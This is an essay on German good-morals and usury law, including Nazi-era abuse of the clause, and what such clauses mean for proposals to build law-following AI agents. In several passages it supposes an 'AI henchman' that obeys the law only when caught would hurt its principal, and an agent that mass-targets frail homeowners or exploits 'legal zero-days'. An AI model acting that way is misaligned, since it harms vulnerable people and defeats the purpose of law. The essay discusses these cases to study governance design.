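# Good-morals, unconscionability and unfairness clauses: how law takes in morality, and what that gives a law-following AI

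## Legal permission, moral wrong and the clauses that connect them

Legal systems leave much immoral conduct alone, but they also contain provisions that refer judges to a moral standard, such as good morals, conscience, good faith or fairness, rather than describing a forbidden act. The judge then decides what the standard requires in the case at hand. Germany, the European Union, England, Australia and the United States all have such provisions, which differ in what triggers them, who supplies the moral content, and what happens to a person who falls short of the standard. Lawyers have argued about them for well over a century. Researchers who want AI systems to obey the law now have reason to care about them too, because a system that obeys only the law will behave no better than the law requires.

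In an invented example, a widow of seventy-nine owns a house worth €400,000. Her husband always handled the money, she has never sold anything larger than a car, and a nursing home wants a deposit by Friday. A dealer who knows all this offers her €120,000 in cash. He tells her no lies and makes no threats. She reads the contract and signs it before a notary.

The dealer has plainly exploited the seller, but the sale is unobjectionable in form. Two adults agreed in writing on a price for something one of them owned. Courts do not usually ask whether a price is fair, and reasonably so, since people sell cheaply for all sorts of reasons, as parents do when they sell a flat to a daughter. The seller would still have an arguable case in Germany, England, Australia and the United States, and in each country it would rest largely on a moral standard.

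### Rules, standards and general clauses

The *lawful-harm gap* is conduct that is morally wrong or harmful but legal. Such conduct is common. A man who promises a dying friend to look after her dog, and takes it to a shelter the week after the funeral, has wronged her but probably broken no law. Much of the gap is deliberate. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, Fordham Law Review) notes in a footnote that many immoral actions are legal, "often rightfully so". Few people would want to live under a state that fined them for every broken promise. The gap as a whole is therefore not a defect, and the interesting part is the one that includes the dealer's conduct.

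A *rule* is a legal norm whose content is set before the conduct it governs. A speed limit is a rule. The driver can read it on the sign, and a court needs little more than a measurement to apply it. A *standard* leaves much of its content for a judge to decide after the conduct. The duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because nobody can look up in advance how slowly they must drive on a wet road outside a school.

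The content of a legal standard often comes from outside the legal texts. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe research on how people decide whether it was negligent to omit a precaution. Jurors gave far more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and the loss it would have prevented, although most scholars think that costs and benefits should decide the matter. Language models leaned the same way. On this evidence, jurors take "reasonable" to mean something close to "usual", a meaning that no one could have got from reading the statutes.

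A *general clause* goes further in the same direction. It is a statutory provision that states an open value, such as good morals or good faith, and leaves courts to decide what it requires. A swimming pool notice that forbids running is a rule, while one that asks bathers to behave decently works like a small general clause. A famous example in the German Civil Code voids any legal transaction that offends good morals. Reasonable care is a standard for accidents, but good morals could bear on a loan, a will, an employment contract or the sale of a widow's house.

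These are differences of degree, and they change over time. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to design AI systems, points out that court disputes make the law more complete as precedents accumulate. A general clause that courts have applied for decades therefore has much more content than its wording suggests, and someone who wants to know what it requires must read the cases.

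### An agent that refuses to break the law

The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues concerns AI agents, which they define as systems that can do whatever a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. They accept that a statute would need a broader definition. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Even if an agent is loyal, meaning that it consistently acts for its principal's benefit, its designers still have to decide what it does when the principal's interest conflicts with the law.

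The article calls one possible design an "AI henchman". A henchman obeys the law only where the consequences of disobedience would be too bad for the principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would expose the cargo. A *law-following AI* is an agent built to refuse illegal orders and illegal means to lawful ends. If the principal says "get back the money my former partner owes me", the agent may write letters and prepare a claim, but it may not break into the partner's bank account.

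Such an agent can break the law in the strict sense only if the law imposes duties on it, and at present legal duties fall on people and on entities such as companies. O'Keefe and colleagues propose to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties even if they had no rights. They compare such an agent to a knife. We blame the stabber, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so. Kolt and colleagues show that a designer can already hold an AI system to the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to machines.

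A harder problem is that many laws depend on a state of mind. The dealer's conduct looks bad largely because he *knew* of the widow's situation, and critics doubt that an AI system can know or intend anything in the relevant sense. *Law-Following AI* replies that lawyers can understand many mental states by their function. An intention, for instance, consists at least in large part of a plan or disposition to bring about some end and to avoid what would frustrate it. This approach seems workable for intention but may work less well for the attitudes that moral standards concern, such as taking advantage of someone, though the paper leaves the choice among approaches open.

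### Why the gap matters to the proposal

The main argument for building an AI to obey the law, rather than to be good, is legitimacy. Developers who give their systems moral constraints have to choose the morality, and they are a small and unrepresentative group. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the controversy over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when an attempt to make generated pictures more diverse led the system to portray German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. In a democracy, elected legislatures make the laws and independent courts review them. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, courts can settle disputes about it, and its prohibitions are, the argument goes, clearer than moral ones.

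The case for law is persuasive, but relying on law leaves the lawful-harm gap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law is often silent on important moral questions and encodes only a small subset of a community's values. They therefore call legal alignment, their name for designing AI systems around legal rules and methods, a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, "necessary, but not sufficient". They also warn that strict compliance can itself be unjust, and that some breaches of law, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, are morally desirable.

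O'Keefe and colleagues claim in a footnote that law-following constraints would solve "most of the problems" that moral constraints on AI are meant to solve, but they don't quantify "most". They do not claim that law alone will always be enough, or that agents should never reason about morality. Whether the footnote is right depends on how much harmful conduct falls in the gap between law and morality, and on how much of that gap the law's own moral provisions already cover.

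The gap may be larger for AI agents than for people. A human dealer can find and visit perhaps a few dozen frail homeowners in a year. An agent told to buy houses as cheaply as possible could search death notices and property records, work out who urgently needs cash, and send thousands of polite and truthful letters in an afternoon. Kolt and colleagues point out more generally that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale, and that lawmakers wrote most laws with human limits in mind.

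They also worry about agents that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Such an agent might find what other researchers have named "legal zero-days", previously unnoticed weaknesses in a legal framework. They suggest designing systems that use accepted methods of legal interpretation, or that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and not only as a way to avoid sanctions. This would help with loopholes, but it would not obviously help the widow. No statute governs house prices, so the dealer has not exploited a loophole in one, and a court that wants to protect her needs a provision whose purpose includes fairness between the parties.

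General clauses are provisions of that sort, so they appeal to anyone who accepts the argument from legitimacy. A legislature enacted them, so an agent that follows them is still following the law, but they also cover conduct that no specific prohibition describes. If they cover enough such conduct, the choice between a lawful machine and a decent one is less stark than it looks.

When a legislature enacts a good-morals clause, it gives the clause legal authority but leaves out most of the content. O'Keefe and colleagues note in passing that law-following agents will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law says. An agent needs little of this reasoning to understand the law of theft, but understanding a clause on good morals depends almost entirely on it. For such clauses, law therefore loses part of the advantage it was supposed to have over morality.

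### Which laws the agent would have to obey

General clauses make no difference to an AI agent unless someone has told it to follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues are openly undecided about which laws should count. In their summary they refer to "core parts of constitutional and criminal law". In their introduction they add basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and say that obeying such foundational laws matters much more than obeying niche ones. Among their questions for further research, they note that it is much more important for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and that a duty to obey every law may well be too burdensome. They think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when the law should require private principals to use law-following agents at all.

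The article's working definition of violating the law covers any act or omission that contravenes a legal duty, and its examples include torts and breaches of contract as well as crimes. The definition therefore includes private law, which governs dealings between people and companies and includes most of contract law. But the article's list of priorities includes no private law except basic tort law.

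O'Keefe and colleagues discuss contract law mainly as a remedy. They suggest that the law could let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract that a henchman induced them to enter. They present such nullification as a way to police behaviour that is unlawful "or normatively objectionable", and the dealer's behaviour fits the second description. This remedy would protect the victim after the deal, but it would not require a law-following agent to refrain from offering the deal.

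Kolt and colleagues list areas of law for designers to choose from, with agency, tort and property law under private law, and criminal, constitutional and international law under public law. They don't list contract or consumer law, although one of their own examples, a system that avoids fraudulent claims when it markets a product, would fit there.

The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, uses a wider formula. It treats "lawlessness" as a dangerous tendency in a model and defines it as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties *or* to the legally protected interests of the people affected. Because it includes interests, this definition might extend to someone like the widow even where the agent owes her no clear duty.

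Now suppose the dealer uses an agent whose designers worked from the short list. Some criminal codes have an offence of usury or of exploiting the elderly; where there is none, the agent commits no crime. Constitutional law mostly binds the state. On tort, O'Keefe and colleagues themselves note that negligence law does not typically compensate purely financial loss, which is the only kind the widow suffers. Without a criminal offence to stop it, then, the agent would buy the house.

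It might act differently if the list included the moral clauses, but that depends on what the clause does to the dealer and his contract. A clause can make the transaction void, so that no court will enforce it. It can make the dealer pay damages for the harm he caused. Or it can forbid the conduct under threat of a penalty, such as a fine.

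## Contracts void for breach of good morals in German law

German law gives the widow the first of these remedies. Under the first paragraph of section 138 of the Civil Code (BGB), a legal transaction that offends good morals is void. The second paragraph singles out usury, making a transaction void if one person exploits another's predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgement or considerable weakness of will to obtain a benefit clearly out of proportion to what he gives in return. *Invalidity Rules in the German Civil Code* (De Vries, 2022) gives the official translation, which renders *gute Sitten* as "public policy", and mentions "good morals" and "common decency" as alternatives.

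*Gültigkeitsgrenzen eines Rechtsgeschäfts*, lecture notes from the Universität des Saarlandes, compares section 138 with section 134, which covers transactions that break a statutory prohibition. Murder is both illegal and immoral, while parking in the wrong place is only illegal. A contract that leaves a debtor no freedom to run his own business is immoral, although no statute prohibits it. Section 138 therefore covers part of the lawful-harm gap, but only harm that takes the form of a transaction. The court judges the transaction and does not punish anyone for proposing it.

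Some contracts are immoral whatever the circumstances, such as a promise of unconditional submission to another person's will. Others have unobjectionable terms but are immoral because of how they came about. *Bedeutung und Wandel des Maßstabs der guten Sitten im Zivil- und Wirtschaftsrecht* (Kischko, 2017) gives an example close to the widow's case. Selling land far below its market value is not immoral in itself, but it is if the buyer got that price by using his power or the seller's inexperience.

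### The usury test

German legislators dropped usury laws in 1867 and left interest rates free, partly because they believed the laws had created usury. As de Vries recounts, usury did not disappear and interest rates rose, so a statute brought back control in 1880. Section 138 of the Civil Code took over this role when the Code came into force in 1900.

A court applying the usury paragraph first asks whether the two sides' performances are clearly out of proportion. The drafters deliberately set no ratio, although late Roman law had one in the doctrine of *laesio enormis*, which allowed challenges to prices more than double the usual. The judge must consider the market, who bears which risks, and how speculative the deal was.

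The exploited party must also have one of four weaknesses, and the Universität des Saarlandes notes give an example of each. A *predicament* is an urgent need that makes a bad deal look like the lesser evil, as for a businessman close to ruin who borrows from an acquaintance at 10 per cent a month. *Inexperience* is a lack of experience in life or business, either in general or in a particular area. A newcomer to Germany who takes a loan at 20 per cent qualifies, but a merchant who enters an unfamiliar trade does not, because being new to one kind of deal is not enough. *Lack of judgement* means that the person cannot weigh the particular deal sensibly because of old age, poor education or a mental impairment. The example is a simple man with no school certificate whom a salesman talks into buying the *Münchener Kommentar*, a vast commentary on the Civil Code. The example of *weakness of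 will* is a heroin addict in the first stages of withdrawal who borrows at 60 per cent.

The widow probably meets this part of the test in two ways. Her deadline for the nursing-home deposit puts her in a predicament. She is also inexperienced, because her husband handled all the money and she lacks business experience generally. Never having sold a house would not be enough by itself.

The last element is exploitation, which must be deliberate rather than negligent. The usurer must know about both the weakness and the disproportion, or at least think them possible and go ahead anyway.

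A court must find every one of these elements. In 1979 the Stuttgart Higher Regional Court tried to relax this requirement by holding that an extreme enough disproportion could make up for missing proof of exploitation, which lawyers called the sand-heap theorem. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, and most commentators rejected this because judges must apply the statute. In *Sittenwidrigkeit eines Grundstückkaufvertrags* (2021), the Bamberg Higher Regional Court repeated that a particularly gross disproportion cannot substitute for a weakness the seller did not have, though the sale may still be void under paragraph 1.

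### The usury-like transaction

Exploitation is hard to prove because the person who has to prove it rarely knows what the other side was thinking. The dealer in our example knew everything about the widow, but she would have to prove that he did. According to Bitter's lecture slides *Vorlesung BGB AT* (University of Mannheim, 2026), this difficulty is why courts have largely moved from the usury paragraph to the general one. They developed the *usury-like transaction* under that general paragraph.

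The BGH (2012) stated the test in a dispute over land sold for €54,000. A contract can be void under paragraph 1 if the two performances are clearly out of proportion and at least one further circumstance, usually the reprehensible attitude of the party who profits, makes the contract immoral. If the disproportion is *especially gross*, the court may infer that attitude from the price alone. For land, the disproportion is especially gross once one side's performance is worth nearly twice the other's. This rule of evidence more or less accepts, under paragraph 1, the sand-heap argument that failed as a reading of paragraph 2.

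The required state of mind is also less than the usury paragraph demands. According to Bezzenberger's *138-Schema*, a one-page outline for students, the party who gains from the bargain meets the requirement by deliberately using the other's weaker position or carelessly overlooking it. The Bamberg court held in *Sittenwidriges Missverhältnis zwischen Leistung und Gegenleistung bei Grundstückskauf* (2021) that this party need not be aware of the immorality or intend harm. In general, Bitter explains, it is enough to know the facts that make the deal immoral. The Universität des Saarlandes notes give a good reason for this: otherwise the law would reward people who had no sense of decency.

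This helps with the problem of an AI agent's state of mind, which *Law-Following AI* left partly open. A court would mostly consider what the parties gave each other and what the one who profited knew or should have noticed, and would not need to find malice or greed in the agent. An agent's records might be better evidence of these things than a dealer's memory.

German lawyers disagree about whether an excessive price is enough by itself to make a contract void. *Usury-Like Consumer Loan and Employment Contracts* argues, contrary to the prevailing opinion, that the disadvantaged party's vulnerability is a decisive, though unwritten, requirement. Bezzenberger's outline also lists a weaker position as a separate element. The dispute matters most for people who pay far too much without being weak in any obvious way, such as a wealthy collector who badly wants a particular clock.

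### When the price is enough

The courts have set numerical thresholds for the main types of contract. For loans, the disproportion is clear if the interest rate is double the market rate or 12 percentage points above it. Bitter's examples are a 7 per cent loan when the market rate is 3 per cent, which is more than double, and a 25 per cent loan when the market rate is 13 per cent, which is less than double but 12 points higher.

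Before a court can compare the rates, it has to know what the loan really costs. The Universität des Saarlandes notes work through a six-year loan of 10,000 marks from 1979, at a charge of 1 per cent a month. This looks like 12 per cent a year. But the lender calculated the monthly charge on the full 10,000 marks for all 72 months, even though the borrower was paying the loan back throughout, and with two further fees the total cost came to 8,015 marks. Courts long used an approximate formula for the annual rate:

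8,015 × 2,400 ÷ (73 × 10,000) = 26.35 per cent

Here 73 is the number of months plus one. Lenders and courts now have to use a more exact method, but the lesson about monthly rates still holds. The comparison rate comes from the Bundesbank's published averages. In 2005 the average for instalment loans was about 7 per cent, so a loan at a little over 14 per cent would have exceeded the threshold.

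The Federal Labour Court considers a wage clearly disproportionate if it is below two thirds of the collectively agreed wage that is usual in the industry and region. If that usual wage is €30 an hour, the threshold is €20.

For most other contracts, one side's performance must be worth at least double the other's. For land, the BGH accepts 90 per cent more. In 2014 and 2015 it applied this figure to sales below market value as well as above it, and spoke of a price 90 per cent *below* market value. Read literally, that would have let a buyer take a €100,000 plot for €11,000 without raising the presumption. Bitter calls the figure plainly wrong. The right one is about 47 per cent, since €52,632 plus 90 per cent makes €100,000. He notes that a BGH ruling published in 2026 correctly requires one performance to be worth at least 90 per cent more than the other. On this test, the sale of the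 widow's €400,000 house would raise the presumption at any price up to about €210,500, and the dealer paid only €120,000.

Another recent decision, BGH (2025), makes these cases easier to bring. It concerned the sale of a co-owner's share in land. Such shares are hard to value, but the court held that a person challenging the sale need only state the value of the whole property, and that a half share in principle counts as half that value.

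Suppose a dealer sells a private customer a motorcycle worth €10,000 for €21,000. The price is more than double the value, so the disproportion is especially gross. The court may infer that the dealer acted reprehensibly, and the customer does not have to prove what he was thinking. If she were a merchant, she would not have the benefit of this presumption. If the price were €17,000, she would have to point to something else, perhaps that he knew she needed a vehicle that evening to reach a sick child. The court looks at values on the day of the contract, so it would not help the dealer if the motorcycle became a collector's item and was worth €21,000 a year later.

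Online auctions are an exception. In 2014, following its judgment of 28 March 2012, the BGH upheld a judgment against an eBay seller whose car was worth €5,250, more than nine times the bidder's offer of €555.55. Bitter explains that at auctions and flea markets a gross disproportion is not enough to show a reprehensible attitude, and further circumstances are needed. This makes sense because a low price at an auction is weak evidence of the bidder's character. People go there hoping for a bargain, and the seller chose to sell that way. The BGH even dealt on this basis with a car worth €17,000 that went for €1.50 after shill bidding, in which sellers bid on their own goods to push up the price.

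### Relatives who guarantee a debt

A price test cannot work for a surety, who promises to pay if someone else does not and usually receives nothing in return. The leading case began in 1982, when an estate agent wanted his credit limit raised from 50,000 to 100,000 marks and the savings bank asked for security. His daughter signed a printed guarantee for up to 100,000 marks plus costs. She was 21, had no training and no assets, had mostly been out of work, and was earning 1,150 marks a month after tax in a fish factory. A bank employee told her to sign, saying he only needed it for his files. Her father later left the property business for shipping, and the bank lent him 1.3 million marks for a ship. In 1986 it called in his loans and demanded payment from the daughter. The 100,000 marks, before costs, came to more than seven years of her take-home pay at the factory.

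She lost before the BGH. The ninth civil senate, which was responsible for guarantees, held that freedom of contract includes the freedom to promise more than one will probably be able to pay, and that the rules on enforcement against debtors gave her enough protection. The eleventh civil senate had begun to decide similar cases about joint borrowers differently. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the daughter. It held that civil courts must use provisions such as section 138 to review contracts that burden one side unusually heavily and result from structurally unequal bargaining power.

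The civil courts then worked out a narrower test for close relatives. If the surety cannot pay even the running interest on the debt, the burden is grossly excessive, and the court presumes that she signed only out of attachment to the debtor and that the bank took advantage of this. A surety who benefits directly from the loan has a much weaker case. Courts were more cautious about voiding guarantees by spouses than by children who had just come of age, because a debtor can put assets in a spouse's name. In 1997 the ninth senate in effect let the bank collect only if the spouse had later acquired assets. The ninth and eleventh senates kept disagreeing until 2001, when the BGH gave all guarantee cases to the eleventh.

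The idea was older than the constitution the court relied on. De Vries mentions a 1910 Dresden decision in favour of a young woman on a low income who still lived with her parents and had guaranteed their overdue loan in return for an eight-day extension.

Critics say that guarantees are inherently risky and that adults must judge the risk for themselves, unless something more has gone wrong, such as the remark about the files. The objection has some force, since the presumption now protects people whom nobody misled. But a guarantee from someone who cannot even pay the interest is worth very little as security, and apart from protection against hidden assets, it is hard to see what a bank legitimately gains from it.

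### What the parties get back

If a court finds a breach of good morals, the whole contract is normally void. The dealer who charged €21,000 for the motorcycle cannot ask the court to reduce the price to €19,999 and enforce the rest. If he could, he would risk nothing by overcharging, since at worst he would still get the highest permissible price. Courts make exceptions where part of a contract can stand alone, and the parties can make a void sale valid by later agreeing on a fair price.

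Voiding an entire contract can harm the person the rule is meant to protect. Under a separate statute against excessive rents, only the part of the rent above the permitted maximum is void. According to the Universität des Saarlandes notes, the tenant would lose his home if the whole lease were void.

Who owns property that has already been handed over depends on which paragraph applies, because German law treats the contract of sale and the transfer of ownership as two separate transactions. Under paragraph 1 the transfer usually remains valid, so the widow would no longer own the house but could claim it back. Under the usury paragraph the transfer is void too, so she would still own the house and could have the land register corrected. She therefore has a reason to try to prove deliberate exploitation.

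Section 817 further limits recovery. A person who breached the law or good morals by handing something over cannot demand it back. The BGH has applied this rule strictly to undeclared building work, where the contract is void under section 134. A customer who agreed to pay without an invoice, and did pay, cannot recover the money even if the work is defective. An unpaid builder gets nothing for his work either. The rationale is that people who step outside the legal or moral order cannot expect its help. Taken literally, the rule might even prevent the widow's dealer from recovering his €120,000.

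### What the numbers leave open

The presumption depends on the market price used for comparison. In a case about a lawyer's flat fee, the client had agreed to pay €24,581.50 when the statutory fee would have been €3,733.03. The BGH refused to treat the statutory fee alone as the market price. It asked how much work the case had seemed likely to need at the outset and whether the resulting hourly rate would have been excessive. In another case, a bank charged at least €2.95 for an overdraft. For €10 borrowed for one day, this is an annual rate of 10,767.5 per cent, and the BGH held the charge immoral. Bitter objects that the court should have compared the charge with other banks' minimum fees. The Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court has declined to apply the doubling rule rigidly when market rates are very low, because a trivial difference in interest should not void a loan.

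Many cases have no price to compare. Courts have to decide how long a brewery may tie a pub to its beer (25 years is too long), or how much say a bank may have in running a hotel it finances. Bitter's example of exploited weakness is a gift of land that a man of over ninety made from his hospital bed to a woman 53 years younger. Wills are even harder to judge. If a married man leaves everything to his lover purely as payment for sex, the will is void, but it is normally valid if he wanted to provide for her or to thank her for nursing him. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the judge would have to work out the man's motives after his death.

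## Whose morality the courts apply, and how Nazi courts used the clause

A judge who reads the married man's will has to discover his motive and know which motives are immoral, but section 138 does not list them. The drafters of the Civil Code conceded in their explanatory notes, which de Vries quotes in English, that the provision gave judges a freedom "hitherto unknown in large areas of law" and that mistakes could not be ruled out. They relied on the conscientiousness of German judges to keep the provision within bounds.

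The courts took their test from the same notes, though from a passage on a different provision, the later section 826 on damages for intentional harm. Under this test, conduct offends good morals if it contradicts the sense of decency of all fair and just thinkers. The Reich Court, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, adopted this *decency formula* on 11 April 1901, and courts have used it ever since. Anstötz (2023) explains in *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung* that the formula was meant to stop judges from relying on their own moral feelings alone.

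Early commentators did not think judges would find it hard to identify the prevailing morality. On the liberal view that Kischko describes, middle-class society worked out its own moral rules and the state only enforced them. A judge who belonged to that society needed no method for finding out what its rules were. The standard was also modest. One textbook author, von Tuhr, wrote that the law could not impose a refined morality and had to accept a minimum of decent behaviour. But even then commentators told judges to disregard unusually lax opinions, such as those common during and just after a war, so judges already had to decide which opinions counted.

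The drafters had more than popular morality in mind. Their second commission refused to replace "good morals" with plain "morality", and it assumed that a transaction against public order would usually also offend the legal or the moral order. In 1903 Planck, one of the Code's main drafters, wrote that a transaction offends good morals whenever it violates the great principles of modern law, including freedom of conscience, freedom of trade and the free exercise of the vote. On his view, a contract to sell a vote for €50 would be immoral even in a town where everybody sells theirs.

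### Four readings of one formula

Suppose a father pays his adult daughter €50,000 in return for her written promise never to marry a man of another religion. Two years later she gets engaged to one, and the father sues to get his money back. Whether he can rely on the promise depends on how the court understands the decency formula.

The court might ask what most people think. If 70 per cent of adults see nothing wrong with such a promise, the court upholds it. This reading has some democratic appeal, and it turns the question into one of fact that a survey could answer, or perhaps a language model trained on what millions of people have written. But courts have not usually decided this way. According to Kischko, judges who recited the formula often gave reasons unrelated to average opinion.

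The formula, however, refers only to people who think fairly and justly. If many of the 70 per cent answered as they did because they dislike the other religion, the court could leave them out and hold the promise void. But the court must already know what fairness requires before it can decide whose opinions count, so it does not need those opinions.

Critics whom de Vries cites suspect that the formula only looks empirical and that judges decide the answer themselves, without investigating what people think. If so, the father's case depends on whether the judge who hears it sees ordinary family pressure or a bribe.

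The court could also look to the values of the legal order. The Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, protects marriage and religious freedom. On this reading the promise is probably void even if 95 per cent of the population approve of it. Bezzenberger's outline for students lists both prevailing social morality and the basic standards of the legal order under the formula, but does not say which takes priority when they conflict.

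Haberstumpf (1976), in *Die Formel vom Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden in der Rechtsprechung*, tried to establish which reading the BGH used. He reasoned that the formula could bind a judge only if it gave a definite description that the legislature had fixed before the case arose. He analysed six decisions at length and others more briefly, and found that the judges took their standards sometimes from the legal order as a whole, sometimes from shared values, and sometimes from norms that people observably follow. Shared values and observed norms can easily differ. In some trades, for example, everyone sends the buyer's staff a case of wine at Christmas even though they all think it a bad custom.

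Haberstumpf found no ranking of these sources in the BGH's decisions, and found each source vague and full of gaps. He concluded that the decency formula was an *empty formula* that fits almost any answer. On his account, judges choose between the possible standards by their own sense of justice.

Haberstumpf did not think this made the decisions arbitrary. He compared the sense of justice to observation in the sciences. A judge can treat a general moral claim as a hypothesis and test it against rival claims, real and imagined cases, and what would happen to society if courts adopted it. This is a fair description of how good judges argue, but, as Haberstumpf admits, the sense of justice leads people to accept the same statements much less often than observation does. Two people who read the same thermometer nearly always agree.

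He worried mainly that judges would turn the prejudices of one class, such as the upper middle class, into law for everyone. His remedy was to remind judges that their views depend on their background. The advice is sensible, but judges who are certain that all decent people agree with them are the least likely to take it.

### The clause after 1933

In 1933 the law professor Justus Wilhelm Hedemann published a short book that warned against a "flight into general clauses". He thought that judges who relied on them too freely would make the law soft and arbitrary. Anstötz notes that Hedemann found nothing to object to once the National Socialists began to remake the law through such clauses, and quotes a later writer who considered the book more a useful tip to the regime than a warning.

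The new government despised the Civil Code for its individualism but could not replace it quickly. In 1933 Carl Schmitt, the best-known constitutional lawyer to side with the regime, proposed a way to work with the existing law in five guidelines for legal practice. The fourth required judges to interpret terms such as good morals and good faith by National Socialist principles, and to examine every application of them in the same way. In the same article Schmitt opposed letting judges refuse to apply old statutes, which they would seldom need to do if they followed the fourth guideline.

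The 1939 edition of the standard commentary on the Code, written by Reich Court judges, likewise held that popular sentiment based on the National Socialist worldview was now decisive, and it recommended section 138 as especially suitable for applying that sentiment. In form this still appealed to what the people thought, but official doctrine held that Hitler expressed their views, so nobody could cite the people against him. In 1936 Hans Frank, one of the regime's leading lawyers, told the legal profession to ask in every decision how the Führer would decide in their place. Anstötz concludes that "popular sentiment" was a placeholder for Hitler's will.

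The Berlin Regional Court applied the new standard as early as 25 September 1933. A man named Günther had adopted a man named Manasse, who was to take the name Günther. They openly told the local court that they wanted Manasse, a baptised Protestant who had fought at the front, to have a German-sounding name. The regional court held the adoption contract void under section 138, though no statute yet required this. It called the contract an abuse of adoption because the two men wanted a social advantage and not a family tie. It added that the contract hid Manasse's "non-Aryan" origin, whereas the new state wanted to expose people's origins and separate the races.

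The Hamburg Higher Regional Court went further on 27 November 1935. A man whom the regime counted as Aryan had sold his mail-order coffee business to a Jewish buyer, together with the right to trade under the seller's name. He had also promised not to compete, and the buyer had obtained an injunction enforcing that promise. The seller argued that the contracts were void, and the court agreed. It acknowledged that no specific statute dealt with a Jewish owner who kept an Aryan seller's business name, so it relied on the good-morals clause, section 138. It reasoned that most Germans avoided buying from Jews and that the old name would deceive them about the owner.

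The Hamburg judgment is a good test of the majority reading, because the court argued from what it took to be the behaviour of most customers. After nearly three years of state boycotts and propaganda, it may even have been right about that behaviour. If good morals are whatever most people think, it is hard to fault the court's reasoning except by questioning its evidence. A deeper objection has to rest on a standard other than majority opinion.

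Courts also applied the new reading of the general clauses in cases that had nothing to do with race. In April 1935 the Reich Court let a company cut the pension of a senior employee's widow, although the two sides had agreed on a reduced amount three years earlier. The court relied on section 242, the general clause on good faith. It reasoned that opinions about good faith change, and that people with very high incomes could now be expected to make larger sacrifices for the German economy. To reach this result, it expressly abandoned a position it had taken in June 1933. A Berlin court refused to enforce a contract to evade taxes, reasoning that Germans now condemned tax evasion much more strongly. Many courts today would also refuse to enforce such a contract, but without using Nazi slogans.

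In its leading ruling, issued on 13 March 1936, the Reich Court tied good morals to prevailing popular sentiment and the National Socialist worldview. It applied this standard to unfair bargains that fell short of usury. Such a contract was void if the party who profited had shown an attitude that offended "healthy popular sentiment". A court could sometimes infer that attitude from the disproportion between what the two sides exchanged.

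Apart from the reference to healthy popular sentiment, this is very close to the BGH's present test for a usury-like transaction. The judges in this ruling therefore derived both a sensible doctrine about exploitation and a licence for persecution from the same words of the Code.

### Was the general clause to blame?

In *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("unlimited interpretation"), his study of private law in this period, the legal historian Bernd Rüthers argued that the damage came from how judges interpreted the law rather than from one type of provision. A judge who puts the political result first can make almost any text fit it. Other writers describe the general clauses as the gateway through which Nazi ideology entered a code that the regime had otherwise left largely alone.

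A case from August 1935 is good evidence for Rüthers's view. A Jewish man and a German woman, as the court classified them, asked to have their marriage banns published. The Civil Code did not list race as an impediment to marriage. The Königsberg Regional Court refused the request without considering whether any of the listed impediments applied. It reasoned that the marriage would violate what it called the basic law of the National Socialist state, the purity of the race, and held that the Code's provisions covered only marriages that fitted that state's ideas. The Nuremberg law banning such marriages was passed three weeks after the decision.

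In 1934 a Jewish-owned firm applied to change its name and wanted to keep the words "Deutsche Lederindustrie" (German leather industry). The Berlin Kammergericht, a higher regional court, did not need a general clause in this case either. It relied mainly on a provision of the Commercial Code against misleading business names, holding that people increasingly understood "German" to mean "Aryan", so the name would deceive them. The provision was narrower than section 138, but the court read the same ideology into it.

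In January 1936 a group of leading Nazi lawyers announced a more general principle, that judges were not to apply any provision from before 1933 if the result would openly conflict with "healthy popular sentiment". The principle would have applied to a precise rule such as a speed limit as well as to a clause on good morals.

Manasse and the coffee merchant would probably have lost even if section 138 had not existed. The local court in the Günther case had already refused to confirm the adoption because it regarded the contract as a sham. Anstötz points out that the Hamburg court could have used the provision on misleading business names, as the Kammergericht had done, and then considered whether the contract was void for illegality.

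Still, precise wording sometimes helped judges who wanted to resist, or at least to keep to the text. In January 1940 the Reich Labour Court considered whether an employer could use a decree of November 1938, which excluded Jews from economic life, to reduce or cancel the pension of a Jewish employee who had retired before the decree came into force. The court held that neither the wording nor the purpose of the decree covered him. It used the regime's own doctrine to reach this result, reasoning that the legislature expressed popular opinion and had not abolished the duty to pay such a pension. If the judges had only had a good-morals clause to interpret, they could not have pointed to a date or a defined group of people.

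The court did, however, allow for a few exceptional cases in which paying a pension might be incompatible with National Socialist sentiment. According to Rüthers, the exceptions gradually became the rule. The coffee merchant eventually lost, but the lower court in Hamburg had not accepted the seller's argument that the contracts were void, so judges in 1935 evidently still had a choice.

Rüthers seems right that the general clauses were not necessary for what happened, but they probably made it easier. The Königsberg judges had to declare that the provisions on marriage did not apply to a marriage, and anyone who compared their ruling with the Code could see that it departed from the text. The Berlin judges were interpreting a term that the drafters had left judges to define, and they could do so within eight months of Hitler's appointment without appearing to disobey anything. Anstötz selected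 decisions as illustrations and did not count cases, so it is harder to say how much difference the clauses made across all the courts.

### The planned economy in East Germany

East Germany kept parts of the Civil Code in force until 1976. The 1956 East German edition, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, retains the exact 1900 wording of the clause that voids any transaction that offends good morals.

In an early East German case, a manufacturer or dealer in the Soviet zone agreed to deliver toys to a buyer in the Soviet sector of Berlin, who wanted to resell them in West Berlin. The parties calculated the price at five eastern marks to one western mark. The toys did not sell, and the seller sued. The court accepted that the contract was permissible in form but held it void under section 138, reasoning that uncontrolled exports and imports of money endangered the economic plan, however small the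 sums.

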